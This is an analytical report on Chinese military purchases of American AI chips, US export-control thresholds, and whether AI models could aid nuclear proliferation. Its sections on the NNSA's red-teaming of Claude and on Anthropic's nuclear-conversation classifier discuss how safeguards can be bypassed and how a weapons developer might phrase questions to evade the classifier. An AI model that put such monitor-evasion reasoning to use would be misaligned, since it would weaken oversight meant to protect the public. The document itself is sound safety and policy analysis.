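Chinese state bodies publish many of their tenders, and researchers have searched them for American chips. Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for the data company WireScreen in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. More than 540 of them name a particular accelerator, a chip built for AI and similar work, according to WireScreen's press release, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* reports that nearly every branch of the armed forces had sought Nvidia chips, including units that work on nuclear explosive simulations.

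No other procurement study has connected restricted AI chips so directly to nuclear weapons work. But many of the records may only be requests, so "sought", from the Times headline, is safer than WireScreen's "acquiring". The total is also not a count of export violations, because the records begin in 2019, more than three years before the United States limited AI chips as a class, and some of the models sought were versions that Nvidia had made to comply with the first limits.

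In July 2026 The Wire China, a business magazine, compared Nvidia's published list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with WireScreen's database. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply universities, companies and laboratories that the United States had listed for military ties. The buyers included a unit of the armed forces, subsidiaries of three of the largest Chinese defence contractors, and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities close to the arms industry. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the magazine could not show that every deal included them, and it warned that winning a bid does not prove the goods were delivered. Its study used the same database as Costello's, so it does not independently confirm his findings.

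Nvidia replied that companies are free to join its partner network and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us". Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said the United States had used national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies unfairly.

A contract award is some evidence that the supplier could deliver, because Chinese law requires a state buyer to check this before announcing the winner. For that reason, Reuters once studied only tenders with announced winners. Those contracts were worth between about $10,000 and $259,000 each, and none specified what the chips were for, according to the South China Morning Post.

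C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counts at least 56 restricted American AI chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). The true number is probably higher, since C4ADS found that buyers often hide such chips inside large mixed orders. The 56 chips provide little computing power for weapons simulation. If all of them were H100s, they would together reach about 1.9 petaflops in double precision, roughly a thousandth of the speed of Livermore's El Capitan.

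Tenders can also disguise requests for American chips. The blog Live in the Future, summarising a Jamestown Foundation study, reported that several Chinese universities had asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, which only Nvidia's H200 offers. Labs that rent access to chips have none on site to find. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs*, the cybersecurity school at Northwestern Polytechnical University was trying to rent access to H200s in 2026.

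The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is known for missile work, bought a server with eight restricted Nvidia A100 chips in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, which drew on a Reuters investigation. In 2020 BIS accused the university of seeking American technology for missiles. The university also works on satellites and robots, and the server could have been used for any of this work or none of it.

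The best-proven deliveries are of chip-design tools. In July 2025 Cadence, a Californian company, agreed to plead guilty to selling these tools to NUDT without licences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the company admitted at least 59 exports between 2015 and 2020 to a customer that its staff knew was NUDT under another name. Cadence employees installed equipment on NUDT's campus, and the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence also settled with the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) puts the value of the goods at $45.3 million.

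Cadence's admissions are stronger evidence than any tender, but they cover only the sale of its design tools, and the company is unlikely to have known what NUDT's supercomputers calculated. The case also gives weak support to the argument for chip controls, because design tools help China make its own chips instead of relying on American ones.

### What the institutes did with the chips

The strongest public evidence of use concerns China's nuclear weapons academy, CAEP. Lin and Strumpf (2023) found in a Wall Street Journal investigation, *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, that CAEP had bought American chips through resellers in China at least a dozen times since 2020. Many went to its laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, a broad field that includes the modelling of nuclear explosions. One tender from November 2020 was for systems with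 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, including four V100s, a high-end model at the time.

Four V100s can do at most about 28 trillion double-precision operations a second. That is about 28 times the speed that the Cox committee thought in 1999 three-dimensional weapons simulation might require, and about 1/64,000 of El Capitan's speed. Such a purchase could help a group of scientists with their everyday work, but it would not give China close to the American laboratories' capacity.

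Lin and Strumpf also searched CAEP's published research and found at least 34 papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of the papers could have applications in maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six of those were about laser fusion, which is also studied at Livermore's National Ignition Facility. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who reviewed the papers, said that countries use this research to refine their weapons codes when they cannot test. Laser fusion is also studied as a possible source of energy, so the papers show that CAEP used American chips in work relevant to weapons, but not that it used them to design one.

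The hardware was often ordinary. One of the fusion papers relied on an Intel desktop processor and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games, so that work did not depend on the kind of chip that the United States restricted in 2022. Nvidia told the Journal that the chips in CAEP's research were general-purpose ones found in consumer products, and that no company could track where every personal computer ends up. Anyone could buy versions of several of the chips on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. But published papers are a poor guide to the secret work, because CAEP would have little reason to publish calculations about an actual warhead.

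A CAEP affiliate in Beijing has also used TianHe-2, the supercomputer whose Intel processors were part of the reason for the 2015 listing. In 2017 researchers there wrote about the role of Intel chips in the machine and in analysing nuclear reactors. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says the affiliate also does computations for warhead design, but the calculations the researchers described were about reactors.

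In the best-known case involving hypersonic weapons, the chips were only partly American. The China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), in Mianyang, is headed by a major general, and BIS listed it in 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation. The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) reported that a supercomputer there was simulating heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Its processors came from Phytium, a Chinese company that designed them with American software and had them made in Taiwan. The article relied on former American officials and Western analysts, many of them anonymous, for its account of what the supercomputer did.

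The University of Colorado Boulder (2021) reprinted most of the Post article, which also describes papers that CARDC scientists published in 2018 and 2019. The scientists named the Phytium chips they used for their calculations but did not discuss weapons. The papers therefore confirm which chips CARDC used, but the claim that it used them for weapons rests on statements by the officials and analysts. The trade was legal at the time. Phytium had signed an agreement with its Taiwanese contractor that the chips were not for military use, and BIS listed Phytium the day after the article was published.

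A possible leak is a different kind of evidence. In February 2026 an account called FlamingChina posted samples of what it said were more than 10 petabytes of files stolen from the Tianjin supercomputing centre, one of the four organisations listed in 2015. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, a CNN report by Yee, described documents marked "secret" and images of bombs and missiles. CNN could not verify the files, though several experts initially thought they were genuine. In *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, a post on a cybersecurity blog, NetAskari found among the files a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting munition, with computer models of an aircraft carrier and an American rocket launcher as targets.

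The blog's author later came to doubt the leak, and PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reported that other researchers were sceptical too. Even if the files are genuine, the munition appears to be conventional, and the samples do not show which chips did the calculations. TianHe-1A, the Tianjin machine that BIS said had American parts, dates from 2010, so work from 2025 probably ran on something newer.

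### Could they have managed without them?

The clearest claim that China's weapons programmes gained from American technology concerns software. The Washington Post's *Tecnología de EUA para misiles hipersónicos de China*, an October 2022 investigation reprinted in English under a Spanish title, traced more than 300 sales of American technology since 2019 to dozens of Chinese organisations involved in hypersonic weapons or missiles. The reporters used tender and award documents and interviewed six Chinese scientists who worked in military laboratories and universities. One, whose laboratory tests hypersonic vehicles, said, "we can't do certain things without foreign technology". Others said that American software saved time and money on wind-tunnel tests and launches.

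The Post found that the Chinese Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics had bought American programs that simulate the forces of flight. Two military scientists said the academy had been instrumental in China's 2021 test of a hypersonic vehicle, but the Post could not determine whether anyone used the programs to prepare that test. Zona, the maker of one program, said it knew of no direct sale to the academy. Ansys, another American software company that the Post named, said it had no record of the sales in question and pointed to piracy.

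The scientists are anonymous, but they had little obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on foreign products. Their accounts support controls on engineering software better than controls on chips. One scientist said that institutes share such software freely, which they cannot do with processors. Chips are also easier to replace, since a larger number of slower ones can do the same work, whereas an engineering program may be the product of decades of testing.

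There is one sign that a lack of computing power held back a Chinese weapons project. In *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*, Chen reported that Ye Youda, a leading scientist on a hypersonic project in Mianyang, had complained in a journal that the project's supercomputer ran at a tenth of the speed of its American counterpart. A scientist who wants a faster computer has reason to stress the shortage, but Ye had direct knowledge of the work. Despite any delay this caused, China had fielded a medium-range hypersonic glide vehicle by 2021.

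Iain Boyd, who studies hypersonic flight at the University of Colorado, told the Post that without supercomputers the analysis behind such a missile "could take a decade". But China has had fast supercomputers for years, so the relevant question is how much worse its weapons would be if it had to use Chinese chips or older American ones.

In one case, a Chinese team tested an American chip, the Jetson module, in a scramjet controller and claimed that it had helped. According to the South China Morning Post, the team wrote that the module had improved the range and stability of hypersonic vehicles and cut development costs. The experiment involved no flight, so the claim about range cannot have come from it.

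An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use". If that is right, restricting Nvidia's chips would do little to hinder Chinese weapons designers. But Nvidia wants to sell in China, and Chinese military buyers have kept asking for its products even though Chinese regulators have warned against them. The buyers evidently see some advantage in Nvidia's chips. It may be speed, or it may only be that their programs were written for those chips and would take time to adapt.

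The lack of public evidence that American chips helped Chinese weapons design is only weak evidence that they did not. A Chinese laboratory that had gained a great deal from the chips would not publish a comparison showing the gain, and American intelligence agencies that had learned of it might keep it classified to protect their sources. Without public evidence, the claim that the chips helped depends on general reasoning about what faster computers can do.

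There is even less evidence about AI. The published cases mostly concern ordinary simulation, and BIS has not given a Chinese example to support its 2023 warning about foundation models. The Tianjin samples contain one hint of AI-assisted design. NetAskari noticed files that seemed to belong to SurroOpt, a program that uses surrogate models to optimise shapes such as aircraft wings. He describes a reference in the files to an American stealth drone, but nothing that connects them with a warhead or a hypersonic missile.

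## Could AI help a newcomer build a nuclear weapon?

Outsiders know even less about whether AI could help a newcomer build a nuclear weapon than about what China has done with American chips. American government scientists have tested chat models for this danger since 2024, but almost nothing about their results is public. Companies and scholars have had to rely on comparisons with chemical and biological weapons and on estimates of what future models might do.

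### What a test would have to compare

Measuring uplift means comparing two groups of people with the same goal, one that uses the model and one that uses only what it would have had anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a comparison like this in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the policy as saying the company would compare what attackers could achieve "with full model access versus 2023-level online resources". The company assumed that the attackers had money and up to a year, but no expertise at the start.

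The choice of 2023 matters because people already have AI tools. If each company compared its newest model only with its rivals' models, every company might find almost no uplift, even if together they had made the task much easier. The testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, because someone may get around the safeguards or steal the model. They have to choose participants carefully too, because a novice may gain a lot from explanations that a physicist doesn't need, and a physicist may be able to use an answer that a novice can't follow.

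The hardest choice in testing whether AI helps is what to measure, since nobody can let volunteers build a bomb. Testers could ask for a design on paper, as Livermore did in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. Its three physicists took about three person-years using public sources, but that is only a rough baseline, because a new team that finished in one person-year with a model's help might just have been more talented. A convincing test would need several teams with the model and several without it, all working for months.

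The importance of the same test result would also depend on the newcomer. If a state designed its weapon while still making fissile material, faster design might not get it a bomb any sooner. A group that had stolen the material and lacked only a design would gain all the time saved.

Because of secrecy, there are fewer public test results on AI and nuclear weapons than on AI and other weapons. Judging a model's answers takes classified knowledge, and publishing the judgement would be risky. An official who confirmed a correct answer would give away a secret, and one who said an answer was wrong would help a weapon designer rule something out. The NNSA therefore has a reason to withhold even reassuring results, so outsiders can infer little about the danger from its silence.

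### The NNSA's tests and the classifier

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts were "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, meaning they were trying to get dangerous answers out of it. The findings are not public, and they would be weak evidence about current models because Claude 3 Sonnet is long out of date. Anthropic described the work in August 2025 but did not reveal how much help its models had given the testers.

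It announced a classifier instead, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish talk about developing weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a secrecy level that let the company see it, and Anthropic's staff used it to build the classifier.

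The two sides then had to test the classifier without sharing Anthropic's user conversations or the NNSA's secrets. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts based on examples from the agency, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

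The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly, which is the source of the "96%" in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful, because the prompts it missed made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts.

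In real use, hardly any conversations are about making a nuclear weapon. Suppose 100 in a million are harmful and the classifier still catches 95 of them. The usefulness of its flags then depends almost entirely on how often it flags harmless conversations.

| Assumed share of harmless conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of all flags that are harmful |
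|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 1% |

The test could not distinguish these cases. If Anthropic used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of flagging none of those 80. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish the cases either, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99 per cent of the million conversations.

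Anthropic found false alarms when it used the classifier on some of its real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. A second check like this can make a classifier workable even if few of its flags are correct. If the check cleared 99 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms in the third row of the table, 10 would remain beside the 95 harmful conversations, provided it did not also clear many of those.

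The only example Anthropic gave of a correct flag in real use involved its own staff, who were testing its systems with deliberately alarming prompts and did not know about the classifier. A real weapons developer might phrase questions less obviously. The classifier also detects what users ask about and does not measure how much the model could help them. The NNSA may have helped to build it because the models' answers worried its experts, or only because a filter is an easy precaution.

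In 2026 a political dispute put the NNSA's work with Anthropic in doubt. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology.

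The Commerce Department has also expanded its testing of AI models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and companies supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards. The center had run more than 40 evaluations by then, but they cover national security risks in general. The White House had given the Energy Department responsibility for testing AI for nuclear risks in 2024.

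Outsiders are unlikely to learn much from the newer tests. In June 2026 Trump asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework for judging the models was confidential. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or disclose which companies had taken part.

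### Nuclear weapons in company safety policies

Anthropic has published much more about chemical and biological weapons than about nuclear ones, and the gap has widened. Its 2025 threshold for weapons risk covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model that crossed it would need stronger safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons.

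Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new type. Anthropic mentions "weapons development" in general only as an example under a separate threshold, for AI that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. That threshold is closer to the worry about established weapons laboratories than the one about newcomers, and Anthropic wrote that its tests for it would focus on AI research for now.

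The company's test reports follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has sections on chemical and biological risk, cyber attacks and automated AI research, but none on nuclear weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the lower chemical and biological threshold because it cannot confidently rule this out. In June Anthropic (2026) had gone further about Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, concluding that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company added new classifiers for biology and chemistry to the version it released to the public.

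The 2026 table of thresholds no longer includes nuclear weapons and gives no reason for the change. One likely reason is that lack of fissile material would stop most newcomers even if they had perfect instructions, whereas a biological weapon takes much less equipment, so knowledge and skill are a larger part of the difficulty. Another likely reason is that Anthropic can test biological knowledge with outside scientists but depends on the government to judge nuclear answers. Only the first reason suggests that the nuclear risk is smaller. The omission doesn't mean that Anthropic allows its models to help with nuclear weapons, since it presents the policy as only one part of its safety work.

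According to *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that several leading companies had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. The companies' uncertainty is weaker evidence of danger than a measured effect would be, and the finding does not extend to nuclear weapons.

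Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has focused on possible future disasters at the expense of harm that AI already does, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Her criticism would be especially strong for nuclear weapons if models could not provide the help that the safeguards are meant to block.

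Sceptics argue that chat models could not help, because companies train them mostly on public text, which leaves out the secrets of weapon design, and they doubt that a model can go beyond its training data. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply that this view is weakening, because recent models have produced new proofs and proposed new chemical mechanisms. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests that a first weapon would not need new science. The unwritten know-how that MacKenzie and Spinardi described is a stronger reason for doubt.

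### Could AI make fissile material easier to produce?

Help with producing fissile material would matter far more to a new nuclear state than help with design. Allison and Herzog argue that commercial AI models could provide this help without being built for weapons work, because the skills companies develop in them for mathematics, programming and science also apply to nuclear engineering. In their view, AI could advise engineers on how to design and run the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Combined with 3D printing, it might also help a state make parts that foreign suppliers would refuse to sell. They cite several scholars, including Kaplow and Musto in a 2025 chapter on AI and nuclear weapons, who suggest that AI may soon do the work of some of the skilled staff a weapons programme needs.

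The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more doubtful. In Allison and Herzog's summary, he argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, since complexity, unwritten know-how and weak institutions have slowed earlier programmes. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because so many people already use it that a state will have skilled users before it starts. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations.

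The comparison is only partly convincing. A drone pilot can crash a cheap aircraft, learn from the mistake and fly another the same day. An enrichment or plutonium plant is expensive, takes years to build and handles dangerous material, so its engineers have far fewer chances to learn by failing. AI could reduce the number of mistakes, which might save a state a good deal of money, but the state would still need the plant, its equipment and its workforce. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that materials and production capacity would hold back even a state with "superintelligent design aids".

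How much AI could help a state also depends on why it has no bomb. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced states that have all the knowledge needed to produce fissile material but have not made weapons. These states lack weapons by political choice, so better technical advice would probably make little difference to them. States with little nuclear industry could gain more knowledge from AI, but they have the most facilities to build. The states most likely to benefit are in between, with some facilities and trained engineers but recurring technical problems. Iraq before 1991 was such a state, though nobody can say how much time good advice would have saved it.

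### Concealment and detection

A secret programme must also stay hidden until it has produced a weapon. Inspectors and intelligence agencies watch mainly for the production of fissile material, the stage that is hardest to hide. Analysts already use AI to search satellite images and trade records for suspicious activity, and the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. AI might also help a state hide its programme by reducing its need for foreign experts and purchases, which can expose it.

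Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model to explore which side would gain more. It has one score for how well a state could hide a programme and another for how well the rest of the world could find it. The scale is arbitrary, with concealment starting at 20 and detection at 50 in 2025.

Concealment then improves along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991, for example, led to broader powers for international inspectors. In the ordinary case, detection gains five points in year 3 and four points in year 7.

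The difference between the scores determines the chance that the world will discover a secret programme. Discovery is almost certain when the detection score is 30 points higher, and the chance is roughly even when the scores are equal. It never falls below 10 per cent, because a clue may always come out. Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average.

They tested three rates of progress in concealment, which would double the concealment score about every 36, 25 or 7 months if it had no ceiling. They also tested a "moonshot" of larger and earlier improvements in detection, which add 32 points in total by year 6. Finally, they let more states be tempted as concealment pulls ahead of detection, raising the rate of attempts to as much as four times the usual. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

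| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI (36 months) | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace, but not if it improves very fast. Even an undetected attempt may not produce a bomb.

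The first column follows from simple arithmetic. Once concealment is a few points ahead of detection, a secret attempt has close to a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice. With one attempt every 20 years, the expected number of undetected attempts is about 0.045 (0.05 times 0.9) for each year that concealment stays ahead. Concealment overtakes detection after 6.3 years in the limited scenario, 4.4 in the disruptive one and 1.1 in the transformative one. That leaves 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 years of the decade, or about 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 undetected attempts, almost exactly the full simulation's results.

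The results therefore depend almost entirely on when the two lines cross, and on the starting scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose. They report that the results are stable if the initial gap between the scores changes by 20 per cent, which may be true of the order of the scenarios but not of the figures. If concealment started at 14 instead of 20, the lines in the limited scenario would cross after about 8.7 years, and the expected number of undetected attempts would fall by nearly two thirds.

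The moonshot's success in the limited scenario also depends on the ten-year cutoff. By then concealment is only about two points behind detection, and it would overtake it about four months later unless detection improved again. Over 15 years, the moonshot would cut the expected number of undetected attempts by roughly half, compared with the 98 per cent that Allison and Herzog report for ten years.

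One of their policy conclusions is also doubtful. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in their formula the risk is proportional to one minus that minimum, which would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent, so the risk would fall by about 6 per cent.

The attempt rate has some basis in history. Allison and Herzog gave each of the roughly ten advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 programmes a year in total. They compared this with the four secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of these had begun before 1991, and the other two give a similar rate of about 0.06 a year. But the comparison leaves out programmes that were never found, which are the ones the model is about. They acknowledge that the figures for tempted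 states rest on "plausibility rather than precedent".

The largest untested assumption is that nuclear programmes become easier to hide at a rate similar to AI progress. Allison and Herzog took their growth rates from the spread of 3D printing and satellite images, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and recent gains in AI models. None of these measures concealment. A chat model would most plausibly help with design, which is already hard to detect, and a better design would not hide an enrichment plant. AI would weaken inspectors' main source of warning only if it reduced the signs that the plant gives off or the purchases needed to build it.

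In the transformative scenario, concealment overtakes detection about 13 months after the start in 2025, so probably during 2026. AI models have improved very quickly since 2025, but it's hard to believe that hiding an enrichment plant has become easier than finding one in that time. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and it helps show what researchers would need to measure, above all whether AI has reduced the number of specialists, purchases and visible buildings that a secret programme requires.

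For the fastest scenario, they advise relying less on detection and more on limiting the spread of powerful models and reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons, for example through security guarantees. Limits on models would be worthwhile only if the models help with secret programmes, but security guarantees could reduce the risk either way.

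## Which chips do the rules control, and do the thresholds fit weapons modelling?

BIS has changed its computing limits several times since 2022, and its stated reasons have changed too. In the table, TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's current measure of chip speed.

| Date | What BIS did | Threshold | Weapons named in its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for fast chips going to China, and for any item meant for a Chinese supercomputer | Chips: 4,800 on an early version of TPP, plus fast links to other chips. Supercomputers: 100 petaflops in double precision or 200 in single | Nuclear weapons, hypersonic and other missiles |
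| October 2023 | Dropped the test for links; covered more countries, and Chinese companies abroad | TPP of 4,800, or less for chips that pack a lot of speed into a small area | Weapons of mass destruction and advanced weapons, partly through AI models |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second | None |
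| May 2026 | Confirmed that exporters need licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Same chips as in 2023 | Guidance on an existing rule |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | More than 12 million TPP in total | "Weapons of mass destruction", as one example among several |

### How BIS measures a chip

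Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed, and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that did AI arithmetic just as quickly but had slower links, and sold it in China legally. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the condition on links. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it instead adopted a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area. Without this test, a manufacturer could have replaced one powerful chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit, for the buyer to combine.

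National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, gives the TPP formula in words. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula doubles the rate because each one contains two operations. The H100 can do about 494.75 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers:

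TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The H200 has the same processor with faster memory, so its TPP is the same. Both chips score more than three times the 4,800 limit. BIS made an exception, described on the legal database vLex, for chips at or above 4,800 that their makers do not design or market for data centres. This mainly helps sellers of fast gaming cards, who must notify BIS before some sales.

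Chips can work at several levels of precision, and BIS counts the highest score. The H100 gets the same score with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. In double precision (64-bit), it does about 34 trillion operations a second, which would give a score of only 34 × 64 = 2,176.

The supercomputer rule of 2022 applies to any item under American export law, whatever its TPP, if the exporter knows that it will go into a machine in China that meets the rule's definition of a supercomputer. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule from China to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

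### Selling H200s to China

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect in January, loosened the limits. BIS had previously denied nearly all licences for China by default. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just under the limit.

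An exporter has to show that its sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers. Its shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to check the chips' specifications. The exporter also has to list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

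Two other conditions are more directly relevant to weapons laboratories. The sale must not break existing rules on forbidden users and uses, and the buyer must stop forbidden users from using the chips remotely. Both depend on sellers and buyers knowing who the real user is. BIS adopted a performance test in 2022 partly because exporters to China often cannot know this, so the January rule returns in part to an approach that BIS had found inadequate.

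An odd side effect of the change was that BIS would now consider a Shanghai company's application for H200s, but would still deny one from its Singapore subsidiary by default.

### Subsidiaries abroad and rented chips

BIS introduced the licence requirement for such subsidiaries in November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a worldwide licensing system known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, which left some exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

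BIS responded with guidance on 31 May 2026. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, exporters still needed a licence if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country, wherever the customer itself was. BIS allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using the chips they already had, but did not define the term.

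Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries and use them over a network. BIS had once advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

On 19 November 2026 BIS brought rented computing under control. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips involved, including chips at separate sites that work as one system. With H100s or H200s the sum is simple:

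12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

758 chips, or 95 servers of eight, are enough to pass the threshold. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

For AI, 758 H100s is a useful but not enormous number. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same number of chip-hours on 758 H100s would take about five months.

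BIS also made sellers responsible for knowing their customers' customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if a data centre doesn't provide enough information about its users, that counts as a sign that the seller knows of a forbidden use. If a data centre later starts renting to Chinese companies, its operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will decide these applications case by case. It now requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the recipient is an American company.

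The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing inside the United States, because chips in an American data centre have never been exported. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed the legislation, but Congress had not passed it.

### Precision

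A limit on TPP in effect limits the arithmetic used for AI, while physics simulation usually needs more precise numbers. In standard 16-bit arithmetic, 10,000 plus 1 is 10,000, because the format has no number between 10,000 and 10,008. A program that started at 10,000 and added 1 a thousand times would still have 10,000. Neural networks tolerate these small errors fairly well, but a simulation that advances in millions of small steps can drift far from the correct result.

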